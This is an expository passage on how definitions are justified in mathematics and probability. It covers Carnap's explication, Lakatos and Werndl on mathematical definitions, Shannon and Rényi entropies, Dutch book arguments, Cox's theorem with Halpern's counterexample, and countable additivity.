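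The words "in most cases" allow for exceptions. In winter, a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Carnap accepts such mismatches because the concept of temperature lets us state the gas law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, similarity keeps the new concept on the topic, while the other requirements ensure that the change is worthwhile. Fruitfulness is a matter of degree, and simplicity is used only to choose among candidates that meet the other requirements. An explication can therefore be better or worse than its rivals, but nobody can prove it correct.

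Brun (2015) thinks it is a confusion to call explications definitions, and prefers to speak of re-engineering concepts for theoretical purposes. Under either name, the new term's meaning depends on what people need the concept for, as in a problem-driven definition. Carnap later explicated "degree of confirmation", the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis, as a logical relation between statements.

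P. F. Strawson, a philosopher who studied ordinary language, objected that explication changes the subject. Someone who wonders why a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench gets no answer from a physicist who says they are the same temperature. Similarly, someone who asks what people mean by "the witness is probably lying" learns little from a definition of P.

Carnap replied in 1963 by comparing ordinary language to a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, and exact concepts to special tools that each do one job better. He also held that exactness is relative, as De Benedetto (2023) notes. Maher, who defends explication, finds Carnap's reply to Strawson inadequate and offers his own. The comparison is weak because a better tool doesn't help someone who was asking about the pocketknife. But many people are asking about something else. The person facing the die's owner wanted to know whether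 to play, and a new concept that helps her decide is useful even if it isn't quite what she used to mean by "probably". Strawson's objection is strong when the old concept is itself under study, but much weaker when people were using it for another purpose. Carnap's method is being revived, according to *Explication, Description and Enlightenment*, and Maher has used it in the philosophy of science.

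### Definitions that a proof requires

In mathematics, the purpose of a concept may be to make a proof work. The philosopher Imre Lakatos argued this in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), mainly through the history of Leonhard Euler's conjecture about polyhedra (solids with flat faces). Euler conjectured that the number of vertices minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is always 2. For a cube this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, so the result is 4.

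One response, which Lakatos called monster-barring, is to insist that the hollow cube was never a real polyhedron. Werndl (2009), in *Justifying Definitions in Mathematics*, agrees with him that this is a poor way to deal with a counterexample. Monster-barring ignores how the proof works, so the conjecture may still be false for some of the remaining solids.

Lakatos preferred to ask where the proof breaks down. The proof he discusses starts by removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat. This fails for the hollow cube, whose surface consists of two separate pieces. Mathematicians can then build the condition the proof needs into the meaning of "polyhedron". Lakatos called the result a proof-generated definition, but never said exactly what he meant. Werndl takes the phrase to mean a definition that mathematicians need in order to prove a specific conjecture they regard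 as valuable.

Another of his examples is the conjecture that if a sequence of continuous functions, whose graphs have no jumps, approaches a limit, then the limit is continuous too. The conjecture is false if "approaches" means that the values get close to the limit at each x separately. For x between 0 and 1, the functions x, x², x³ and so on approach 0 at every x below 1 but always equal 1 at x = 1, so their limit has a jump. The conjecture is true if "approaches" means uniform convergence, which requires that, for any margin, all the functions from some point in the sequence onwards are within that margin of the limit at every x at once. The powers of x do not converge uniformly, because each one equals 1/2 somewhere below 1, where the limit is 0. Few people would have thought of this stronger condition by reflecting on what "approach" means.

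Lakatos also discusses Constantin Carathéodory's definition of measurable sets, which probability theorists need to extend probabilities from simple events to complicated ones. A set is measurable if it cuts every other set into two parts whose sizes, estimated from outside, add up to the size of the whole. The mathematician Paul Halmos admitted that this definition looks complicated but said that its greatest justification was its complete success in proving the extension theorem. Lakatos concluded that it does not matter whether the concept is intuitive.

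In *The concept of definition*, the computer scientist Paulson reads Lakatos's thesis as essentially that definitions, rather than proofs, are hard to get right. He also explains that many proof assistants, which are programs for checking formal proofs, set x/0 equal to 0 for convenience. This makes useful identities, such as (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z, hold without exception, and it cannot introduce a contradiction, though nobody believes that 0 is what division by zero "really" gives.

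### Definitions of randomness

Some critics say that Lakatos's claims hold only for older mathematics. Werndl therefore chose a twentieth-century subject, ergodic theory, and examined how mathematicians justify its main definitions of randomness. Ergodic theory studies systems that move from state to state by a fixed rule involving no chance, and how random their behaviour can still be. Such a system consists of one of Kolmogorov's fields of probability, whose outcomes are the states, and the rule, which takes each state to the next and preserves the probability of every event.

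In a standard example, a baker stretches a square sheet of dough to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, puts the right half on top of the left, and repeats. Every grain of flour moves by a fixed rule. But if a grain starts at a random place, the record of whether it is in the left or right half at each step behaves like a series of fair coin tosses.

Werndl found three kinds of justification in addition to Lakatos's. A definition has one of these, natural-world-justification, if it captures an idea that people already had and that helps them describe or understand the natural world. The definition of a Bernoulli-system, for example, makes precise the old idea of a process as random as throwing dice. A Bernoulli-system is a system isomorphic to an endless series of independent throws of a die, which may have any number of sides and be loaded in any way. The dough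 is a Bernoulli-system with a two-sided die. Natural-world-justification is the kind closest to Carnap's explication.

Other definitions are justified because they are equivalent, in a natural way, to a condition that mathematicians already valued. Werndl calls this condition-justification, and her main example is weak mixing. A system is ergodic if one cannot split its states into two sets of positive probability such that the system always stays in the set where it started. In 1932 Eberhard Hopf asked which systems remain ergodic when two copies run side by side and count as one system. A wheel that turns at each step by the same irrational fraction of a full turn is ergodic, but two copies of it are not, because the angle between them never changes. If they start within 90 degrees of each other, they stay within 90 degrees.

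Hopf's answer was weak mixing. A system is weakly mixing if, for any events A and B, the probability that A occurs now and B occurs n steps later is close to P(A) × P(B) for nearly all large n. Almost all events therefore become approximately independent of what happened long before. John von Neumann valued the definition because it expresses this idea of randomness, so it also has a natural-world-justification.

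Redundancy-justification, the last of the three, applies when a new definition drops a superfluous condition from an accepted one. For systems that move continuously in time, the obvious definition of a Bernoulli-system requires the system to be Bernoulli when observed at any fixed interval, such as every second, every two seconds or every half second. Donald Ornstein proved in 1973 that if this holds for one-second intervals, it holds for all the others, so he defined a Bernoulli-system by one-second intervals alone. Kolmogorov's first axiom also contains a superfluous condition. It requires the intersection of any two events to be an event, but this already follows from its requirement that the difference of any two events be an event, because the intersection of A and B is A minus (A minus B).

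Confusing these justifications can lead to mistakes. In 1970 Ornstein had given a definition of Bernoulli-systems that avoids any mention of infinite series of throws. It requires a division of the states into finitely many regions such that:

1. Readings of which region the system is in at different times are independent of one another.
2. The readings from all times together are enough to identify the state, with exceptions of probability zero.

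Several philosophers read this definition as a direct expression of randomness because the readings are independent. Werndl replies with a system like a stack of sheets of dough, each kneaded separately. The left-or-right readings are still independent, but no grain ever leaves its sheet, so the system is not even ergodic. The definition excludes this system by requiring that readings identify the state, but Werndl found no convincing argument that randomness requires this. The condition belongs in the definition because it makes the definition equivalent to the older one.

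Werndl criticizes Lakatos for noticing only one good reason for a definition where there are several, and for overlooking how they interact. A definition justified in one way can help to justify another definition in a different way, as the older definition of a Bernoulli-system does for Ornstein's. She shows that other kinds of justification occur even in the subjects Lakatos wrote about. In the theory of measurable sets, for example, many textbooks drop a redundant condition about intersections. She also says Lakatos exaggerates in claiming that proof-generated concepts retain nothing of the naive ones, since the later definitions of "polyhedron" still reflect the everyday idea of a solid with flat faces.

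It is unclear how much of this Lakatos would have disputed, because he never stated how widely he meant his account to apply. Werndl also claims that all four kinds of justification are widespread in modern mathematics, but she bases this on her general knowledge of the subject, not on a count. She leaves open what makes a conjecture or a condition valuable in general. Still, her cases make it hard to maintain that consistency is the only justification a definition needs, since mathematicians had reasons to study these properties of kneaded dough rather than the many others they could have defined.

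### Shannon's entropy

In information theory, axioms and a practical problem lead to the same definition. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) wanted to know how much capacity a channel such as a telegraph line needs to carry the messages from a given source. He set aside what the messages mean as "irrelevant to the engineering problem". The relevant facts are that the sender selects one message from a set of possible messages and that the system has to work for all of them. Strawson could fairly say that this changes the subject for anyone who wants to know how informative a newspaper is.

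Suppose that the possible symbols have probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Shannon looked for a measure H of how uncertain one is about which symbol will come, and set three conditions:

1. H varies continuously with the probabilities.
2. If all n symbols are equally probable, H increases with n.
3. If one breaks a choice down into two successive choices, H for the whole is the weighted sum of the values of H for the parts.

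He proved that only one formula satisfies all three:

H = −K (p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

The positive constant K only sets the unit. With K = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and H is 1 bit for a toss of a fair coin. Shannon called H the entropy of the probabilities because the same formula has that name in physics.

Shannon illustrates the third condition with the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The formula gives an entropy of 0.5 × 1 + 0.333 × 1.585 + 0.167 × 2.585 = 1.459 bits. The same choice can be split into two stages. The first is between the symbol with probability 1/2 and the other two together, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The second, needed only half the time, is between the other two symbols with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, which has an entropy of 0.918 bits. The total is again 1 + 0.918/2 = 1.459 bits.

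A die shows why the conditions force this formula. The key step, according to Csiszár (2008, *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures*), is to prove that H for n equally probable outcomes is proportional to log n. Eight such outcomes amount to three successive fair coin tosses, so their H must be three times that of one toss. A similar argument that also uses the second condition proves the result for other values of n. A throw of a fair die therefore has an H of log₂ 6 = 2.585 bits. The throw can also be split into two stages. The first determines whether the result is in the group 1–3, in the group 4–5, or a six, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The second determines which face of the group it is. It has an H of log₂ 3 bits in half the cases, 1 bit in a third of them and zero in the rest, or 1.126 bits on average. By the third condition, the first stage must have an H of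 2.585 − 1.126 = 1.459 bits. The same argument works for all rational probabilities, and continuity extends the formula to irrational ones.

The other route starts with the channel. Suppose a source produces the symbols A, B and C independently with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and an engineer wants to send them as strings of zeros and ones, using as few digits as possible on average. She might send A as 0, B as 10 and C as 11, which takes an average of 1.5 digits per symbol. No code that encodes each symbol separately does better, because if two symbols had one-digit strings, the receiver could not distinguish the third from a sequence of those two.

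She can use fewer digits per symbol by coding blocks of symbols. The best code for pairs, which gives the shortest strings to the most likely pairs, averages 1.486 digits per symbol, and the best code for triples averages 1.471. Shannon proved that coding longer blocks can bring the average as close to 1.459 as one likes, but never below it. He lists all blocks of N symbols from the most to the least probable. A block with probability p gets a string of at least log₂(1/p) digits but fewer than log₂(1/p) + 1, taken from the binary expansion of the total probability of the blocks listed before it. No two strings can be confused, and for independent symbols the average length per symbol is between H and H + 1/N. With blocks of 100 symbols, it is below 1.47. Sometimes a code can reach the limit without using blocks. For four symbols with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the strings 0, 10,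 110 and 111 average 1.75 digits, which is exactly the entropy.

This gives entropy an operational meaning, that is, a role in the answer to a practical problem. A noiseless channel that carries 1,459 bits per second can carry almost 1,000 symbols per second from the first source, and no code can exceed that rate. The three conditions mention neither channels nor codes. Shannon wrote that his theorem about them was "in no way necessary for the present theory" and served mainly to make his definitions more plausible. He said the real justification for the definitions lay in their implications.

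Shannon was right that the measure's consequences justify it more than its axioms do. If someone rejected the third condition and weighted the second stage of a choice differently, it would be hard to show that they had misunderstood the word "uncertainty", but they would still need 1.459 digits per symbol. However, the coding result supports this measure only for people whose costs are proportional to the average length of a message.

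Entropy later helped mathematicians prove a conjecture in ergodic theory, that two systems can be equivalent by an older criterion, spectral isomorphism, without being isomorphic. Kolmogorov, who had worked on information theory for several years, brought entropy into ergodic theory in 1958, and Yakov Sinai gave the definition its present form in 1959. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy of a system is the most information per step, on average, that one can get by recording which of finitely many regions the state is in. Isomorphic systems have the same entropy. An endless series of fair coin tosses has 1 bit per step and an endless series of throws of a fair die has 2.585, so the two are not isomorphic, although they are spectrally isomorphic. According to Werndl, Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the only one of the main definitions of randomness in ergodic theory that is proof-generated, and it also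 has a natural-world-justification, because it measures how much information a system produces.

### Rényi's alternatives

Shannon's entropy is the average of −log p over the symbols, so that rarer symbols count as more informative. In a paper of 1961, Alfréd Rényi, who also proposed the axioms for conditional probability, considered other kinds of mean in place of the ordinary average. He kept one of the properties that follow from Shannon's conditions, additivity: if two sources are independent, the entropy of both together is the sum of their entropies. This leaves a whole family of measures, one for each value of a number α, the order:

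H_α = log(p₁^α + … + pₙ^α) / (1 − α)

The formula is undefined at α = 1, but as α approaches 1 it approaches Shannon's entropy. For the source with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, the family includes these values:

| Order α | Entropy in bits | Remark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.585 | Logarithm of the number of possible symbols |
| 1/2 | 1.519 | |
| 1 | 1.459 | Shannon's entropy |
| 2 | 1.363 | |
| Infinite | 1.000 | Depends only on the most probable symbol |

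The other orders violate Shannon's third condition. With order 2, making the choice in two stages gives 1.424 bits instead of 1.363. Csiszár notes that, except for orders 0 and 1, these entropies also lack subadditivity, so two sources together can have more entropy than the sum of their separate entropies. Suppose two coins both land heads with probability 5/12, both land tails with probability 1/12, and give each of the two mixed results with probability 1/4. Each coin then lands heads with probability 2/3. With order 2, the entropy of the pair is 1.710 bits, while the separate entropies add up to only 1.696. It seems odd to call this a measure of information, since the pair would contain more information than the two coins separately, even though the coins are not independent.

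Most of Rényi's measures therefore do badly as analyses of the word "information", but several turned out to be answers to practical questions. Suppose that each further digit doubles the cost of a string. The engineer's strings 0, 10 and 11 then cost 2, 4 and 4, or 3 on average, which is the cost of a string of log₂ 3 = 1.585 digits. L. L. Campbell proved in 1965 that the lower limit on this equivalent length, under costs of this kind, is a Rényi entropy. When costs double with each digit, the entropy has order 1/2, and longer blocks can bring the figure down towards 1.519 but no further. The engineer needs a different measure for the same source because the problem has changed.

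Csiszár lists further uses in random search theory, bounds for coding over noisy channels, and cryptography. In cryptography, the measures help with privacy amplification, in which two people turn a partly leaked secret into a shorter one that an eavesdropper knows almost nothing about.

### What the axioms for information have produced

Csiszár, an information theorist, ended his 2008 survey by asking what the work on axioms for information measures had been worth. Like Shannon, he holds that a quantity deserves the name "information measure" because of theorems that show its operational significance. By that standard, he knew of one case where axioms had led to a new measure of practical interest, and one other, Rényi's, where they had started research that found uses for a previously insignificant measure.

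Jan Havrda and František Charvát introduced the new measure in 1967. They changed Shannon's third condition so that the second stage of a choice is weighted by a power of the probability of reaching it, instead of the probability itself. With the power 2, the measure is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 it is 0.611, which is also the probability that two independent symbols from the source differ. Calculated in two stages, it is 0.5 for the first choice plus 1/4 (the square of 1/2) times 0.444 for the second, again 0.611. Statisticians have used this version to bound the probability of error in deciding between several hypotheses, though Csiszár thinks it may be older than the axioms. Physicists call the family Tsallis entropy, after a 1988 paper.

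Two cases in sixty years is not many, although the figure is one expert's recollection and not a systematic count. Csiszár adds that this line of work had become a branch of the theory of functional equations, and that its main results of the previous thirty years interested mainly specialists in that field. He thinks better of axioms for rules that infer a probability distribution from incomplete information. Those axioms state directly what a good rule should do, so a measure that emerges from them already has a use in inference.

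He also credits the axioms with proofs that measures with certain desirable properties do not exist, which no list of applications could provide. In 1974 János Aczél, Bruno Forte and Che Tat Ng considered measures that are additive and subadditive and that do not change when one relabels the outcomes or adds an impossible one. They proved that every such measure is a weighted sum of Shannon's entropy and the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes. That logarithm jumps as soon as an impossible outcome becomes even slightly possible, so no measure other than Shannon's entropy, up to the choice of unit, has all these properties and also varies continuously when there are two outcomes.

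## Deriving the probability rules from requirements on belief

Csiszár preferred axioms that state directly what a good rule of inference should do. Two well-known arguments take this approach to the probability axioms. Both start from the practical question of how strongly to believe things one isn't certain of, and are meant to show that any acceptable answer obeys Kolmogorov's rules. If either argument works, it explains why someone who believes "even" to degree 0.6 and "odd" to degree 0.6 is making a mistake.

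### Credence as a betting price

Bruno de Finetti and Frank Ramsey connected degrees of belief with betting in the 1920s and 1930s. De Finetti defined a person's probability for an event as the price at which she would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise.

Suppose Ann has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it won't. She considers 0.60 a fair price for a bet that pays 1.00 if it rains, and for one that pays 1.00 if it doesn't, so a bookmaker can sell her both for 1.20. Exactly one of them will pay, so she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the two bets from her for 0.80 and collect 1.00. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each acceptable to the bettor, that together guarantee her a loss.

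The same kind of argument supports Kolmogorov's fifth axiom, on adding probabilities. Suppose rain and snow can't both fall tomorrow, and Ann has credence 0.3 in rain, 0.2 in snow and 0.6 in "rain or snow". The bookmaker sells her the bet on "rain or snow" for 0.60 and buys separate bets on rain and on snow from her for a total of 0.50. If she wins the first bet, she pays out the same amount on one of the other two, so she loses 0.10 whatever the weather.

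By the Dutch book theorem, which generalizes these cases, anyone whose credences break the rules for finitely many events is open to a Dutch book. By the converse theorem, nobody can make a Dutch book from finitely many bets against credences that obey the rules. We can prove the converse by calculating Ann's expected gain using her own credences. A bet on rain bought at 0.3 gains 0.7 with probability 0.3 and loses 0.3 with probability 0.7, so its expected gain is 0.21 − 0.21 = 0. The same is true of every other bet at her prices, and of any finite collection of them. A collection that lost money in every outcome would have a negative expected gain, so no such collection exists.

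The Dutch book argument also needs the converse theorem, because a sure loss would be no reason to obey the probability rules if people who obeyed them faced one too. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives such arguments three premises, one of which is a mathematical theorem, or sometimes the two theorems combined. Nobody disputes the mathematics, but people disagree about whether credences fix betting prices and whether a sure loss reveals a fault in someone's beliefs.

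### Are credences prices?

Somebody may bet 1 euro on rain but refuse the same bet for a million euros, although she believes in rain just as strongly in both cases. Kerkvliet and Meester (2018), in *A behavioral interpretation of belief functions*, admit that their conditions on betting exclude such behavior, and say that they are considering highly idealized agents. To address this, one can keep the stakes small or measure the payoffs by a utility function instead of money, but a utility function needs axioms of its own, and neither approach helps with a person who never gambles.

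De Finetti defines credence as the betting price, so the question of whether the price measures credence correctly cannot arise. This is an explication in Carnap's sense, and Strawson's objection applies to it, because a person who refuses all bets can still, it seems, believe that it will rain. It is safer to treat the price as a way of measuring credence. The link between the two is then a bridge principle, which can fail for a particular person without making her credences meaningless.

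The derivation depends more on the assumption that Ann has a *single* price. Kerkvliet and Meester describe a man who claims to be a child's father when there is no evidence either way. Under Kolmogorov's axioms, the credences that he is and that he isn't must add up to 1, and people often start from 1/2 each. Kerkvliet and Meester would rather assign 0 to both, because a lack of evidence for something is not evidence against it. They measure belief by the highest price at which a person would buy a bet, and let her selling price be higher.

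Suppose Ann would pay at most 0.30 for a bet on rain and at most 0.30 for a bet on no rain, and would sell either for 0.70 or more. If she buys both, she pays 0.60 and receives 1.00. If she sells both, she receives 1.40 and pays 1.00. The bookmaker can't win for certain, although her degrees of belief add up to only 0.6. Kerkvliet and Meester prove that a person never faces a sure loss if she meets three conditions:

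- She accepts any bet that wins whatever happens.
- Her willingness to accept a bet doesn't depend on the size of the stakes.
- If she accepts each of two bets, she accepts both together.

Their proof also shows where additivity comes from. If Ann would pay 0.3 for a bet on rain and 0.2 for one on snow, then by the third condition she would pay 0.5 for the pair. The pair pays the same as a bet on "rain or snow", so her buying price for that bet is at least 0.5. By the same reasoning, if she would sell the separate bets at 0.3 and 0.2, her selling price for "rain or snow" is at most 0.5. Her credence must be exactly 0.5 only if her buying and selling prices are equal. Kerkvliet and Meester allow the prices to differ, add a further condition, and derive Glenn Shafer's belief functions, a rival to probability in which belief in "rain or snow" may exceed the sum of the beliefs in rain and in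 snow.

### Does a sure loss make a belief irrational?

Ann may never meet a bookmaker, and if she does, she can see the trick and decline the bets. *Preference-Based Arguments for Probabilism* (Christensen, 2001) objects that Dutch book arguments connect beliefs to preferences, which don't clearly belong to the study of what one has reason to believe. A prize for believing in ghosts would also be a practical reason to change one's credences, but it would not be evidence that ghosts exist.

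The usual reply is that the loss only reveals an inconsistency in Ann's prices. She knows that the bets on rain and no rain together always pay 1.00, yet her prices for them add up to 1.20. She values the same thing at two different amounts, and she could discover this without a bookmaker. Ramsey may have meant something like this. Vineberg (2016) reports in *Dutch Book Arguments* that Ramsey mentioned the possibility of a book only in passing, and that people have argued ever since about what he intended to show and whether any version of the argument is cogent.

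This reply improves the argument, but it assumes that the value of a pair of bets is the sum of their separate prices. The Ann who would pay 0.30 for each bet would pay 1.00 for the pair, and her reason is sensible, because each bet is a gamble on its own but holding both removes the risk. The reply works against credences of 0.6 and 0.6 only if those are prices at which she would buy each bet regardless of what else she held.

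The requirement to avoid sure losses comes from the problem, at least for people who need their beliefs in order to act. So does the requirement of a single price for buying and selling, if someone has to quote a price before she knows which she will do. For anyone who may decline to trade, the single price is assumed because without it the proof yields an inequality where Kolmogorov has an equation. Indifference to the size of the stakes is also assumed for the sake of the mathematics, since no bettor with limited money needs it.

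### Cox's requirements on plausibility

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox published a derivation of the rules of probability without mentioning bets or frequencies. In *The Algebra of Probable Inference*, Cox (1961) bases the derivation on two axioms. The first is that the probability of a statement on given evidence determines the probability of its negation on the same evidence. The second is that the probability that two statements are both true depends on the probability of the first and the probability of the second assuming the first is true.

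He illustrates the axiom about "both" with Sir John Mandeville's report that one could still see Noah's Ark on Mount Ararat on a clear day. For this to be probable on Mandeville's testimony, it must be probable that he wrote from memory and not from fancy. If he did, it must be probable that his memory was sound, and if it was, that he or his informants had really seen the Ark.

Cox did not fix a scale for probability because he wanted principles that hold however one measures it. One can likewise measure the steepness of a staircase in different ways, such as by its angle or by the ratio of a step's height to its width.

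Van Horn (2003), in *Constructing a logic of plausible inference*, spells out what the proof needs. In simplified form, there are five requirements:

1. The plausibility of a statement, given a state of information, is a single real number.
2. Plausibilities respect logic. For example, equivalent statements are equally plausible, and "it will rain or it won't" has the highest possible value.
3. The plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and never rises when A becomes more plausible.
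4. The system can deal with three statements that have almost any combination of plausibilities.
5. If B has plausibility y, and A has plausibility x assuming B, then "A and B" has plausibility F(x, y). The function F is continuous, and it increases with x and with y unless one of them stands for impossibility.

Let z be the plausibility that Mandeville wrote from memory, y the plausibility that his memory was sound if he did, and x the plausibility that there had been a real sighting if both were so. There are two ways to calculate the plausibility of all three together. One can combine y and z, and then bring in x, or combine x and y, and then bring in z. The results must agree because they concern the same statement:

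F(x, F(y, z)) = F(F(x, y), z)

Multiplication satisfies this functional equation, since x(yz) = (xy)z. János Aczél proved that every continuous and strictly increasing solution F becomes multiplication when rescaled by some increasing function w, so that w(F(x, y)) = w(x) × w(y). A further equation comes from calculating the plausibility of "B but not A" in two ways, and it determines how negation works. Some increasing function p therefore turns all the plausibilities into numbers that obey the probability rules, with p(not A) = 1 − p(A).

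So one can rescale plausibility into probability, but it need not be probability already. Suppose Ben reports the square of what other people call the probability. He gives heads and tails a plausibility of 0.25 each, so the two don't add up to 1 as probabilities must. But he still meets Cox's requirements. He multiplies plausibilities for "and", since p² × q² = (pq)², and if A has plausibility x, he gives "not A" the plausibility (1 − √x)². Cox notes that any power of the ordinary probabilities obeys the same multiplication rule, and picks the first power because it is "more convenient".

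In *An Axiomatic Framework for Belief Updates*, Heckerman (2013) correctly states that, by Cox's theorem, a measure of belief must be a monotonic transformation of a probability. But he then concludes that probability is "the only admissible measure of absolute belief", which goes further than the theorem does. The choice of scale is harmless until Ben uses his numbers as prices. A bookmaker would then buy his bets on heads and on tails for 0.25 each and collect 1.00. Cox's theorem doesn't connect plausibility with action, so Ben needs a bridge principle to know which scale to bet on.

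### Jaynes's use of the theorem

Jaynes built an approach to statistics on Cox's result. In *Probability Theory*, Jaynes (1996) calls the resulting rules "uniquely valid principles of logic in general". They apply to any statement, such as one about a single die, without reference to chance or repetition. To his surprise, Jaynes agreed with Kolmogorov on nearly all technical questions. He thought that requirements of rationality and consistency implied each of Kolmogorov's axioms, for all practical purposes, and gave them a deeper foundation.

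Jaynes also wrote that Kolmogorov's system lacks half of what applied probability needs, namely principles for assigning probabilities on incomplete information. Cox's theorem doesn't supply these either. Someone who thinks a die may be loaded can start with a probability of 1/2 or 1/100 that it is, and meet all of Cox's requirements either way. Jaynes had separate principles for choosing the starting probabilities, based on symmetry and maximizing entropy.

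Jaynes accepted infinite sets only as well-behaved limits of finite ones. *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability* (2015) points out that this is a problem because Cox's theorem can fail on finite sets.

### Halpern's twelve points

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern gave an example of such a failure in *A Counterexample to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011; conference version 1996). His example uses a domain of twelve points in four groups of three. Each point has a weight, and nearly all degrees of belief are ordinary conditional probabilities calculated from the weights. But whenever the evidence leaves points 10, 11 and 12 all open, he shifts a tiny amount δ of weight from point 10 to point 11.

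| Points | Weights within the group | Belief in the first point, given the first two | Belief in the first two, given all three | Belief in the first point, given all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3, 2, 6 | 3/5 | 5/11 | 3/11 |
| 4–6 | 5, 6, 8 | 5/11 | 11/19 | 5/19 |
| 7–9 | 3, 8, 8 | 3/11 | 11/19 | 3/19 |
| 10–12 | 3, 2, 14 | 3/5 | 5/19 | (3 − δ)/19 |

In each row, F must combine the two middle values into the last one. The rows for points 4–6 and 10–12 therefore give F(3/5, F(5/11, 11/19)) = F(3/5, 5/19) = (3 − δ)/19. The other two rows give F(F(3/5, 5/11), 11/19) = F(3/11, 11/19) = 3/19. The two results differ, so F does not satisfy the functional equation. No rescaling can turn the beliefs into probabilities, because F would then become multiplication on the rescaled values and would satisfy the equation.

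Yet Halpern proves that F can be arbitrarily smooth, and strictly increasing wherever neither value is zero, with the belief in "not A" equal to 1 minus the belief in A. Cox's proof fails because it compares the two ways of combining three plausibilities only where all three occur in one chain of nested events. In the twelve-point example, 3/5, 5/11 and 11/19 never occur together in such a chain.

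A bookmaker could exploit these beliefs if he is allowed to offer conditional bets, which both sides cancel if the condition fails. A bet on point 10 that is cancelled unless 10 or 11 comes up costs 3/5. Together with three fifths of a bet on "10 or 11", it pays exactly what a plain bet on point 10 pays, but the plain bet is slightly cheaper. If the believer buys the combination and sells the plain bet, he is certain to lose about δ/19. The Dutch book argument therefore works on a small finite domain where Cox's does not, but it relies on assumptions about prices.

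### The density condition and its defenders

In 1994, Jeff Paris gave a rigorous proof of Cox's theorem using an extra assumption called density. It requires that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, some chain of nested events has successive conditional plausibilities arbitrarily close to those numbers. Since F is continuous, the functional equation then holds for all values. But no finite domain has enough events to satisfy density. Halpern, in *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, considers the assumption neither natural nor reasonable because many practical problems are finite.

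One can instead assume that F and the rule for negation obey their equations for all numbers. Halpern acknowledges that Cox made this assumption in 1946 and that he had missed this in his own earlier paper. The assumption works for finite domains, but it restricts how F treats values that no belief in the domain takes, and it is hard to see why a believer should care about those values.

Van Horn's fourth requirement is a form of density that applies to the system as a whole, and he defends it by appealing to the theory's purpose. He wants a logic of plausible reasoning that works for every subject, as deductive logic does, and such a logic should be able to handle three unrelated statements with almost any plausibilities. Even a single statement's plausibility can take a whole range of values as the information varies. For example, if someone knows only that a point lies on the perimeter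 of a right triangle with a certain width and height, the plausibility that it lies on the vertical side should rise smoothly as the triangle gets taller.

Halpern had himself proposed requiring the same F in all domains, and called this perhaps the most reasonable way to rescue the theorem. He still objects that this requirement excludes any notion of belief with only finitely many degrees. Van Horn replies that Halpern doesn't say why one would want such a notion, though a doctor who can distinguish only five levels of confidence might want one.

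Van Horn's defence succeeds if the problem is to find one rule for every person and every subject, but it changes what the theorem is about. A person whose only beliefs were those in Halpern's twelve-point example would satisfy Cox's two axioms, and one could criticize her only for following a rule that would not work elsewhere. Van Horn (2017) later derives probability as the necessary extension of classical propositional logic, with a uniqueness theorem for finite domains that requires neither density nor continuity.

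The 2003 requirements differ in how far they follow from the problem. Agreement with logic clearly follows from it, and so does the idea that "A and B" should not become less plausible when A or B becomes more plausible. Density follows only if the problem is universal reasoning. Smoothness is included mostly to make the proof work. *The Cox Theorem* says that neither Cox nor Jaynes justified the differentiability of F "except by hand waving", and that continuity is no less problematic.

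The requirement that F be strictly increasing is a mixed case. If a chain of testimony is only as strong as its weakest link, F(x, y) is the smaller of x and y. This function satisfies the functional equation, but no rescaling of x and y turns it into multiplication, because strengthening the stronger link makes no difference. Van Horn says that many people find this wrong and others don't. The theorem fails without strict increase.

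Van Horn considers the use of a single number to represent belief the most important point of disagreement. Shafer objected to it with the example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Someone who knows nothing about this might give 1/2 to "life" and 1/2 to "no life". If she instead divides her belief equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", life gets only 1/3. Van Horn answers that the longer list includes the information that life needs planets, so the two numbers belong to different states of information. He also argues that a single number is the simplest option and lets one choose by maximizing expected utility. That is a reason to prefer probability for making decisions, but it doesn't show that Shafer's pairs of numbers, one for belief and one for doubt, are inconsistent. Cox's derivation excludes such pairs by assuming a single number, and de Finetti's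 does so by assuming a single price.

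## Two disputed parts of the probability axioms

De Finetti's bets and Cox's requirements both lead to the rule for adding the probabilities of two incompatible events, and therefore of any finite number of them. Kolmogorov's sixth axiom extends the rule to infinitely many events. The extension makes no difference for a die, which has finitely many outcomes, but some people who use probability for credences reject it. Others object to Kolmogorov's definition of conditional probability because it leaves some questions unanswered that seem to have an obvious answer.

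### Countable additivity

Countable additivity requires that, for any infinite sequence of events A₁, A₂, A₃, …, no two of which can happen together, the probability that one of them happens equals the infinite sum P(A₁) + P(A₂) + P(A₃) + … For example, if someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, the first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the probability that it comes on an odd-numbered toss is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. Kolmogorov's axiom instead requires that if each event in a sequence includes the next, and no outcome belongs to all of them, their probabilities approach zero. Given his other axioms, this is equivalent to countable additivity.

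Shafer and Vovk credit Émile Borel with bringing countable additivity to the centre of probability theory in 1909, when he stated and more or less proved the strong law of large numbers for coin tossing. Under this law, the proportion of heads in an endless series of fair tosses approaches one half with probability 1. Bernoulli's theorem, which is about finite series, doesn't need countable additivity.

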